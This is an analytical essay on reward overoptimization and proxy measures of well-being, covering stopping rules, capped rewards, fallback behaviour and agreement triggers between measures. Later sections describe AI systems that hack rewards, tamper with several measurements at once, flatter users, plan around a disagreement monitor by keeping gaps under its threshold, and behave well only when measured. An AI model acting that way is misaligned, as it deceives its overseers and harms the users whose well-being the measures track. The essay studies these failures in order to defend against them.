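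In 30,400 tests in small simulated environments, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases under ordinary training. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the environment. It loses this much because it stops as soon as any possible true reward within the permitted angle might fall, even though most would still rise.

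The guarantee holds only if θ is at least as large as the true angle. If θ is too small, the result can be as bad as training without the rule, whereas an overestimate only stops training too soon. The paper suggests estimating θ from expert judgements or from how the developer learned the proxy. The angle between two well-being measures cannot replace these estimates, because the measures may share an error.

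The paper also describes a training objective that doesn't depend on the path training takes:

J₁(π) − ‖R₁‖ tan θ × ‖η⊥‖,

where η⊥ is the part of η at right angles to the proxy. Maximizing it gives the policy with the best worst-case reward.

Calculating η exactly is impractical for a large language model, so developers use rougher rules. Stopping after a fixed number of training steps is unreliable. *SimHack* (2026) found that the same starting model can begin exploiting its reward at very different times under different training recipes, and that a model that exploits its reward more often at the start doesn't necessarily reach a high rate of exploitation sooner.

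Waiting for the proxy to level off is also unsafe. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that the true reward may start to fall while the proxy is still improving, and recommends a protected source of evidence about quality.

*EvalStop* (2026) used separate evaluations to decide when to stop jobs in a simulated training workload. Of the jobs it stopped, 98% were overoptimized, and it stopped only 1.5% of healthy jobs. When a rule instead stopped jobs once their training loss leveled off, about 52% of the stopped jobs were overoptimized. Early stopping saved 24% of the planned computing with evaluations after every 5% of training, but less than 1% with evaluations after every 30%. A company that has to wait a month for follow-up reports would need to slow training down to benefit much from early stopping.

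### Optimizing an incomplete goal

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) why someone eventually has to stop a system with a fixed goal. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world, and limited resources force trade-offs between them. A robot receives a proxy objective that covers only some of these attributes and keeps changing the world to increase it.

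The paper's example is a recommendation system that affects ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The person's utility is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The table adds invented starting values and assumes that no attribute can fall below zero. The proxy is the sum of ad revenue and engagement quality.

| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Community | Proxy | Utility |
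|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The robot helps at first, because revenue and engagement start out low, but then it takes too much from the other two attributes. Revenue and engagement rise together throughout, so a trigger that compared them would never fire.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimizing any fixed incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level if two conditions hold. Extreme changes in any direction must be impossible or undesirable, and at least one attribute the proxy omits must be able to fall far enough.

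Switching the robot off prevents further loss, but choosing when to do so is difficult. If the robot might destroy any amount of an attribute the proxy omits for a tiny gain in the proxy, switching it off immediately gives the best worst-case outcome but gains nothing.

If the robot never wastes resources, the person can keep utility rising by choosing a proxy made up of the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resource, and updating it as conditions change. This is guaranteed to work as long as the robot changes the world slowly enough between updates. In the example, the proxy should consist of revenue and engagement until all four attributes reach 5. At that point there is no reason to prioritize any attribute, and the robot should stop, with utility at its maximum of 20.

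Holding the omitted attributes constant is also safe, but it would achieve nothing here because diversity and community already use 98 of the 100 units of resource. Combining the two methods makes utility converge to the maximum, provided each update lets the robot trade only the most valuable attribute against the least valuable one and the robot holds the rest constant.

The person in this model can see every attribute, including those the proxy omits. A company that left out community well-being because it could not measure it would not know when to update the proxy.

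Updating a measure also requires a sound test of whether it has failed. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) shows that a natural test becomes misleading as a system improves. Suppose a good reply must be both polite and helpful, and a company checks its politeness detector by how well the detector's scores separate good replies from bad ones. Once the assistant has learned to be polite, nearly all of its bad replies are polite too, so even a perfect detector can't separate them from the good ones.

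If q is the share of bad replies that are polite, a perfect detector has an AUC of 1 − q/2. In their tests on two other tasks, the AUC of perfect detectors fell from 0.833 to 0.515 and from 0.922 to 0.519 as the systems improved. A company that retrained its detector in response could make it worse, because the new data would contain hardly any rude replies. In an experiment with heart recordings, this kind of retraining damaged the detector and led to more violations of the rule it was supposed to enforce. Cieślak and Łubiński recommend testing each detector on the failures it is meant to catch and keeping examples of those failures for retraining.

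### Capping reward models

A developer can limit each measure separately instead of stopping all training at once. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues tried this in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023) with a small language model that continued everyday conversations. One reward compared the wording of the model's reply with that of a reference reply, and the other compared their intent, such as asking a question. An average of several other text metrics stood in for human judgement.

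As training raised either reward, the evaluation score improved and then declined. Moskovitz and colleagues called the turning point the proxy point. Because the two rewards were correlated, the best pair of reward levels differed from the proxy points they found for each reward alone.

They then used these levels as limits. Simply capping each reward did worse than holding each reward at its level and keeping the model close to its pretrained version, perhaps because training with the cap was less stable. Setting the levels 10% too low made performance plateau sooner, and setting them 10% too high let training continue past the useful range. Finding the levels required some access to the true evaluation, which early stopping also needs.

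*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) later tested the method on larger models. The method held the proxy reward near its limit, but the "gold" reward used as the truth kept changing, because replies of different quality can earn the same proxy score. Using the lowest score from four reward models also failed to solve the problem, because all four could overrate the replies as they became less like the reward models' training data.

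Dai and colleagues instead kept training within the range of the reward model's data by giving the lowest possible value to any word choice that the data did not support. When replies contained only supported choices, the reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons, against 58.1% for other replies. With this restriction, the gold reward kept rising. The method assumes that the reward model is reliable within its own data, so it would not correct a consistent human preference for flattery.

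Other constrained methods limit different quantities. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes Safe RLHF, which maximizes helpfulness while keeping a separate measure of harm below a ceiling on average, and a successor that replaces the average limit with a high-confidence guarantee. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) sets minimum requirements. For an assistant, this could mean raising satisfaction only while a later report of well-being stays above a floor. A floor is easier to justify than a cap because the company doesn't have to know the exact point at which satisfaction becomes misleading, though it does need a later report it can trust.

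### When stopping does harm

Both the off-switch game described earlier and the incomplete proxy model give stopping a value of zero. They assume that things stay as they are once the machine is off, but people's situations can still change.

Someone who has talked to an AI companion every night for months might write one night that they can't go on. Their use has never been higher, but their follow-up reports have been getting worse, so this disagreement sets off the trigger. If the fallback is to do nothing, the replies end in the middle of the crisis. Silence could be the worst available response even if the trigger correctly detected a harmful dependence.

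Suppose continuing as before is equally likely to be worth +2 or −6, an average of −2. A system that assigns silence a value of zero would stop. If silence is worth −8, continuing is better, and a plain, approved reply that keeps the person talking while it connects them to a crisis service may be better than either continuing or silence. The company therefore has to estimate the value of stopping, as it does for any other action.

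If a company never withdrew a companion from people who depended on it, the products that created the most dependence would be the hardest to shut down. The harm of withdrawal is a better reason to change how a company stops than to rule out stopping. The company can halt further training at once, move existing users to an approved version, close the service to new users and phase it out with notice. It should also test the fallback on conversations about crises before relying on it.

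Permanent inaction is also a problem for more capable systems. *Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs* proposes doing nothing as the default when every option looks bad. One reader replied that a strict rule would be "absolutely paralysing" if almost any action has some remote chance of a bad outcome, and suggested making the system loss-averse instead. If losses counted three times as much as gains, an action with a 99% chance of +1 and a 1% chance of −1 would score 0.96 and go ahead, but a strict veto would block it.

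Another reader suggested a fallback in which the system keeps its options open, gathers information and talks to the people involved, but noted that an untrusted system might do more harm this way than by doing nothing. The essay's author agreed that doing nothing forever is a bad strategy for people and would eventually be one for AI. Doing nothing is therefore best treated as temporary, with a time limit and a person responsible for ending it.

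### Models that miss the fallback

A well-chosen fallback is useless if the system doesn't switch to it. In *Lost in the Fallback*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested four small models built to choose from a fixed list of options, such as where to send a customer's request. Each list had fifteen ordinary options and one fallback that covered all remaining categories. The researchers gave each model the same input twice, once with the correct category as an ordinary option and once with it moved into the fallback.

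When the fallback became the right answer, one model's accuracy fell from 97.9% to 23.1% on a set of questions it had already classified correctly. The wording of the fallback also mattered. The researchers defined it in two equivalent ways, either by listing its categories or by excluding the ordinary ones. Depending on the model and the data, between 18.2% and 81.0% of inputs were classified correctly with both wordings and both positions of the correct category.

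They also tested a rule for handing a question to a slower, better model. The models received estimates of each option's quality, the extra cost of deferring and the weight to give that cost. Deferring was correct only if the gain in quality exceeded the weighted cost. Changing the weight changed the right answer, and no model got any question right under both weights. Two of the four models never deferred. When the researchers supplied the results of the arithmetic, two models made no mistakes, but another still got fewer than half of the questions right under both weights.

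These models had about 4 billion parameters each, so the error rates probably don't apply to the strongest assistants. The best remedy was to have the model only name the category and let a fixed table choose the option. One model then handled 65.8% of inputs correctly in both positions, compared with 21.0% when it chose directly. A disagreement trigger can work the same way, with ordinary code comparing the gap with the threshold and starting the fallback.

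## Optimizers that move every measure together

Ordinary code can start the fallback reliably, but only if there is a gap for it to detect. An optimizer that raises every measure by the same amount produces no gap. The argument that this will happen has three premises:

1. Some actions within the system's reach raise every measure without raising well-being.
2. A strong enough search finds them.
3. The trigger removes the failures that make the measures disagree and leaves these.

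If all three premises hold, the remaining failures trigger no alarm, so a long run without alarms is little evidence of how people are doing. There is a serious objection to each premise.

### A patient who wanted a higher voltage

The objection to the first premise is that it may not describe anything real. If someone says they are happy, smiles, keeps choosing the same thing and still says they are happy a year later, it is hard to say what they lack. A hedonist, who thinks a good life consists of feeling good, would say they lack nothing.

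A medical case comes close to testing this. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* describes a 33-year-old German man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety, whom the neurologist Matthis Synofzik and two colleagues wrote about in 2012. The man had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. When the stimulator needed a new battery, Synofzik tried several voltages and asked the man to rate his feelings from 1 to 10.

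| Voltage | Happiness | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 10, with a huge smile | None |
| 5 | "Fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

They settled on 3 volts, which left both feelings at roughly normal levels. The next day the man said he felt fine, but he asked for a higher setting so he could be "a little happier" in the coming weeks, and Synofzik refused.

At 4 volts, the man's ratings agreed with his smile and with his request the next day. At 5 volts his anxiety came back, so the measures disagreed. A system that raised the voltage as far as it could without setting off a disagreement trigger would have chosen 4 volts from the settings in the table.

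Nobody knows whether 4 volts would have been bad for him. Synofzik argued that people's moods need room to rise and fall with events, and he and his colleagues saw no evidence that the extra happiness would benefit a patient. The man later stopped coming to checkups. His wish was not unusual. *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* reports interviews with 18 patients, seven of whom had short periods of abnormally high mood and energy after a change of settings. Most of the seven enjoyed these periods and wished they had lasted longer.

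The case therefore supports a modest version of the premise, that a few quick measures can all agree without showing whether someone is better off. A hedonist could accept this version. The user who loses a friend because of an assistant's flattering advice is a clearer example, because that user would probably agree that the advice did harm once they learned what had happened. The premise is strongest for a short list of quick measures and weakens as the list covers more of a person's life.

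### Whether a search would find such actions

Fooling five measures at once may be harder than helping someone. If so, an optimizer would usually find the honest improvements first.

This objection gets stronger as the search covers more candidates. Suppose one candidate action in 10,000 raises every measure without helping. A search through 100 candidates has a 1% chance of finding at least one such action. With 10,000 candidates the chance is 63%, and with 100,000 it is almost 100%.

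An optimizer that finds a silent failure will choose it only if it outscores the best honest action. The failure may not outscore that action on a scale with a maximum. If good advice already earns five stars from nearly everyone, flattery can barely raise the rating. Minutes of use have no such maximum, so an honest action is more likely to lose on that measure.

The experiments with AI judges described earlier show that ordinary training can find shared errors without a deliberate search for them. Whole ensembles of reward models overrated lists and long summaries, and in the medical experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, the stronger training judge and the panel both gave higher scores to less accurate answers. The models were small and the optimization was moderate, so the second premise does not require an unusually capable system, but it does require a shared error that is easier to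 exploit than it is to do the task well.

### What an agreement filter achieves

The third premise can be checked with algebra. Suppose a company keeps only the candidates on which two measures agree. In the earlier model with normal errors, the gap D between two equally noisy measures is independent of their average M. D contains only the measures' own errors, so it is also independent of true well-being G. Because all three are jointly normal, D adds no information about G once M is known:

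E[G | M = m, |D| < τ] = E[G | M = m].

Among candidates with the same average score, those the measures agree on are no better for people than those they disagree on. With the variances used earlier, an average score of 4 implies an expected well-being of 2.29 whether the gap between the measures is 0 or 2.

The filter also leaves fewer candidates to choose from. If it rejects half of 100, the best remaining average falls from about 3.3 to 3.0, and the winner's expected well-being falls from 1.9 to 1.7.

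An agreement filter does help under other conditions:

- **One measure is noisier.** If the own error variances are 0.9 and 0.1, a high average usually owes more to the noisier measure. Requiring exact agreement at an average of 4 raises expected well-being from 2.29 to 2.52. Giving more weight to the better measure achieves the same gain without rejecting anyone's candidate.
- **Some errors are huge and affect only one measure.** In the earlier example of rare, large errors, dropping actions with a gap above 3 raises the expected well-being of those with an average above 5 from 0.93 to about 3.0. If both measures share the large error, it stays at 0.93.
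- **Own errors grow on unfamiliar actions.** A wide gap is then a sign that the average itself is less reliable.

The premise is therefore right about shared errors, but it understates the trigger's value when measures fail separately and badly.

### Failed attempts that leave traces

Another objection to the third premise is that moving every measure together is difficult, so early attempts are likely to move only some of them. The trigger would fire on these attempts, and the company would learn of the problem before later attempts stopped setting it off.

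*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) makes this argument and builds a test around it. The paper defines measurement tampering as subverting several measurements at once so that an outcome appears good when it is not. One of its four datasets consists of short programs that may or may not remove a diamond from a simulated vault, with three automatic checks of whether it is still there. When all three checks report a diamond, the case is a "real positive" if the diamond is present and a "fake positive" if it is gone. The checks agree in both cases, so disagreement between them cannot separate the two.

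Roger and colleagues trained a language model to predict the checks. They then trained a simple classifier on that model's internal activations to distinguish programs whose checks conflicted from simple programs known to be free of tampering. They wanted to know whether a classifier trained on conflicting checks would also recognize tampering that left the checks in agreement.

According to the team's own summary, *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, this technique did best on most of the datasets, but on most of them it fell well short of a detector trained on the true answers. On a dataset of programming solutions and their test results, it did worse than the simplest methods. Test results often conflict there without any tampering, because a program with an honest mistake can pass some tests and fail others. Well-being measures have the same weakness, since the new parent's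 mood and sense of meaning conflict even though nobody has tampered with either.

The experiment used fixed examples, so nothing was trying to avoid detection. Roger and colleagues point out that a system in training has an incentive to produce results with no sign of tampering. Its output may then contain many real and fake positives but very few of the inconsistent cases that a detector could learn from. They suggest that people could add handwritten examples of partial tampering.

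The objection is therefore a reason for a company to watch closely at the start of a run. If alarms rise and then disappear, the system may have stopped failing, or it may have learned to fail without making the measures disagree. Keeping the early alarms and checking later versions for the behaviour that triggered them can help to tell which happened.

The benchmark has had little influence. A later reviewer of the summary found only two citations of the paper and no other work on the same forum that used the datasets directly. The reviewer also doubted that anyone can build robust, redundant measurements for most of the important tasks people want AI to do. Improving well-being is a good example of such a task.

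### Selection with no intent

A silent failure can happen in three ways, and each calls for a different response. The simplest doesn't require any intent from the AI, because the company does the optimizing when it discards the versions that set off alarms.

Suppose a company tries 1,000 versions of an assistant, of which 80 fail in a way that makes the measures disagree and 20 fail without making them disagree. The trigger fires on 90% of the first group. It also fires by chance on 5% of the second group and 5% of the sound versions.

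| | Before the trigger | After the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Failures with a gap | 80 | 8 |
| Silent failures | 20 | 19 |
| Silent share of all failures | 20% | 70% |

The trigger removed 73 of the 100 failures, which is a good result, but the company would be wrong to assume that the 27 silent failures it missed are like the ones it caught. If silent failures tend to score well and the company picks the surviving version with the highest average score, it is more likely to pick one than their small number suggests.

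### Training that penalizes disagreement

A company might go further and subtract the gap from the training reward. The invented figures below show three ways an assistant could behave. The penalized score is the average minus half the gap.

| Behaviour | Click | Smile | Later survey | Average | Gap | Penalized score | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest help | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Good |
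| Flattery | 1.6 | 1.4 | −0.3 | 0.9 | 1.9 | −0.05 | Bad |
| Flattery that also colours the later survey | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.7 | Bad |

Training on the average leads to plain flattery, a failure the company would notice because it sets off the trigger. Training on the penalized score instead leads to the third behaviour, which doesn't set off the trigger, so the company would miss the failure. If the third behaviour had been out of reach, the same penalty would have led to honest help.

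*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on mathematics that show what can happen when agreement itself earns the reward. The researchers trained language models without an answer key. The model wrote eight answers to each problem, and the most common answer became the candidate. The researchers then used Lean, a proof checker, to try to verify it. If the proof succeeded, the answers that matched the candidate earned the reward. The researchers compared several rules for what to do when the proof did not succeed.

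The table shows results for one model, Qwen2.5-7B. AIME and AMC are mathematics competitions, and the last column is the average score on nine tests of various abilities.

| Rule when the proof fails | AIME 2024 | AMC | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 4.4% | 22.4% | 29.5% |
| Reward the majority anyway | 0% | 14.8% | 34.2% |
| Give no reward | 11.7% | 41.1% | 43.2% |
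| Penalize the majority and reward the more popular of the other answers | 13.8% | 47.3% | 43.9% |

Rewarding an unverified majority left the model worse at competition problems than it was before training. Most of the improvement over that rule came from withholding the reward. But on school-level problems, the model trained on unverified majorities scored 90.5%, about the same as with the other two rules. The majority is usually right on easy problems, so a company that tested only those would have missed the decline on competition problems.

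Agreement between a model's answers did not reveal its errors either. When Chen and colleagues trained a smaller model on majority votes alone, its repeated answers to most problems soon agreed, but it still got about 40% of the MATH-500 problems wrong.

The size of the collapse is uncertain. In *JURY-RL*, rewarding the majority answer whether or not the proof succeeded led to a score of 14.8% on AMC. By the paper's formula, this is the same as plain majority voting, yet a separate run of plain majority voting scored 38.7%, so results probably vary a great deal between runs. Rewarding consensus is dangerous, but it does not always lead to collapse. A Llama model scored 22.0% on AMC when the majority answer always earned the reward, compared with 17.5% before training and 26.1% with the best rule.

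The proof checker served as an anchor even though only 84.5% of the answers that passed were correct. It relied on other software to translate each problem into formal language first. No comparable check exists for whether a conversation was good for someone.

### An alarm as a penalty or a filter

Experiments from *Steering RL Training*, a project advised by Neel Nanda and Josh Engels, complicate the argument so far, which suggests that a company should never train against its alarm. Researchers trained a small language model on programming problems in an environment with a deliberate flaw that let it earn full reward without solving them. With no safeguard, the model learned to exploit the flaw in every run and did so on about 79% of test problems.

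The researchers then added monitors of varying accuracy that flagged suspected exploitation. In some runs a flag reduced the reward, and in others it only removed the sample from training.

| | Flag reduces the reward | Flag removes the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation with a perfect monitor | About 0% | 0.9% |
| Runs in which exploitation exceeded 20%, across all monitors | 1 | 4 |
| Programming ability at equal monitor accuracy | Slightly lower | Slightly higher |

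The penalty suppressed exploitation better than removing samples did, because removal gave the model no reason to avoid the flaw. With removal, closely related behaviour kept growing even when the monitor was perfect. Removal also failed to keep the monitor out of the optimization, because exploits the monitor missed still earned rewards.

The results showed some sign of the predicted drawback. In runs where exploitation emerged, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points between the start and end of training, while it changed little in the other runs. Exploitation emerged in only a handful of runs, so this evidence is suggestive at most.

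These results are good evidence for penalizing a known fault when a monitor can recognize it directly and the system can earn the same reward honestly. The case for penalizing disagreement between measures is weaker, because disagreement is only a symptom, and a system can remove it while keeping the fault. A company that does penalize disagreement should keep another check out of training, because penalized disagreement is no longer an independent warning.

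### An agent that plans around the trigger

The third way is for a system to know about the trigger and plan with it in mind. Selection and training usually produce clumsy failures first, but a planner can reject a plan that would cause a gap before trying it. If the threshold is 1.0, the planner can choose a plan with a gap of 0.9. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 narrows its options but does not help if it can move the measures together.

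Roger and colleagues explored this possibility with stories GPT-4 wrote about a fictional AI that had to reach a profit target and would face several separate audits. In some stories the AI planned to earn the money, and in others it planned to make the auditors believe that it had. The detector trained on inconsistent cases did better than the other techniques but was still far from perfect. A story about deceiving auditors is also easier to recognize than a real plan to deceive them, which may not be described honestly.

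Which defence is useful depends on the source of the failure. Keeping a measure secret may be essential against a planner, but it makes no difference to blind selection, because the candidates have no information about any of the measures. A planner could also behave well whenever it expected to be measured. Agreement between the measures would then be accurate, but only for the occasions when they were taken.

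### How held-out measures wear out

All three kinds of silent failure are less likely if some measure is left out of the optimization. But a company can optimize for a held-out measure without training on it, by training many versions of a model and releasing the one that scores highest on that measure.

Suppose true well-being across training runs and the error in the held-out measure are independent, and each is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

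| Runs compared | Expected reading of the winner | Expected true well-being | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

The winning run is better than a typical one, but half of its apparent advantage is error. If true well-being varies less between runs, with a variance of 0.1, the best of 100 runs has an expected reading of 2.6, but only 0.24 of that is real improvement. The same problem can arise informally when a company's engineers check the held-out score after each run and use it to adjust the next one.

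Testing the winning version again on new users removes the part of the overstatement that comes from chance, but not the part that comes from how the version behaves. For example, a version that habitually flatters people will get an inflated held-out score every time. Detecting this kind of error requires a measure that the behavior doesn't inflate.

Using a held-out measure to choose between versions makes it unreliable more slowly than training on it does. The limit on overstatement described earlier grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates, so going from 10 runs to 1,000 raises it by about 73%. Under the same assumptions, Afrin and Shihab prove that the winner's expected shortfall from the best available candidate is at most twice that limit. A company can use a held-out measure for a few major decisions without exhausting it, provided the company records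 how many versions it compared. It should keep one more measure for a final check and not use the result to choose a different version.

A held-out measure can also have the same blind spot as the target. In their study of rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues developed a signal that doesn't rely on an outside judge. They showed the model a rubric, let it write answers, and calculated how much less likely the model would be to write those answers without seeing the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to write as if it had seen the rubric, even when it hasn't.

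Across four training runs, this signal correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. With the weaker training judge, it stopped improving partway through training, around when the panel's score peaked, so a developer could have used it to decide when to stop. With the stronger judge, it kept improving to the end, even though judges without the rubric preferred the original model. The signal depends on the rubric, so it could not detect problems the rubric had left out.

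### Measures from later and from other people

Measuring well-being after a delay helps because some harms take time to appear, and because a monthly measure gives an optimizer few chances to learn from it. But delay doesn't guarantee that the measure is independent of the optimizer, since an assistant that talks to someone every day can influence how they remember the month and what they think a good life looks like.

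Other people may notice problems that the user misses. Nautilus recounts a 1986 case report on an American woman who had a brain electrode for chronic pain and could control the current. She found the stimulation intensely pleasurable and sometimes spent whole days using it. Her choices and her pleasure agreed, so comparing those two measures would not have revealed a problem. But she lost interest in her husband and children, neglected her hygiene and several times developed an irregular heartbeat. Her family eventually pressed her to get help.

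That case also shows the value of measuring outcomes outside a person's mind, such as friendships, work and physical health, which are harder to change by changing how someone feels. Schermer's *Health, Happiness and Human Enhancement* discusses a patient who was very happy with brain stimulation although it had not reduced her obsessive-compulsive symptoms. A trigger that compared her mood with a symptom scale would have fired, leaving her doctors to decide what the difference meant.

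Outside outcomes are still proxies. Someone can keep a job and a marriage and still be miserable, and an assistant rewarded when a user meets friends could fill the user's calendar with visits nobody enjoys. Relatives may want something other than what is good for the person, and asking them requires consent, which a person who is isolated or controlled by a partner may not be able to give safely.

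### Rotation, reasons and limits

Rotation means changing which measure is held out in each round of training. It helps within a single round, because the model isn't trained on the held-out measure in that round. Over many rounds, though, every measure becomes a training target, and a model that keeps what it learned from one round to the next is in effect optimizing their average. Replacing measures that have already been used as targets with new ones works better than rotating the same few, but good new measures are hard to find.

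A more ambitious defence is to check why the measures agree. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes finding the normal explanation for a pattern in trusted cases, then testing whether it also applies to a new case. People might usually click "satisfied" and report a better month because the assistant solved their problem. If both measures rise when it has solved nothing, the agreement has a different cause. Nobody has a dependable way of making this comparison inside a model. Roger and colleagues tested a simple technique based on a similar intuition, and it worked on the diamond dataset but not on the other three. A reviewer can make the comparison roughly by reading conversations from a version of the assistant that scored well on every measure.

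Limiting the search is the only one of these defences that doesn't need a better measure, and it can lower the best score by relatively little. Suppose again that one candidate in 10,000 is a silent failure and that scores are normally distributed. Expanding a search from 100 candidates to 10,000 raises the expected best score by about half, from 2.5 to 3.9 standard deviations above the mean, but it raises the chance of including a silent failure from 1% to 63%.
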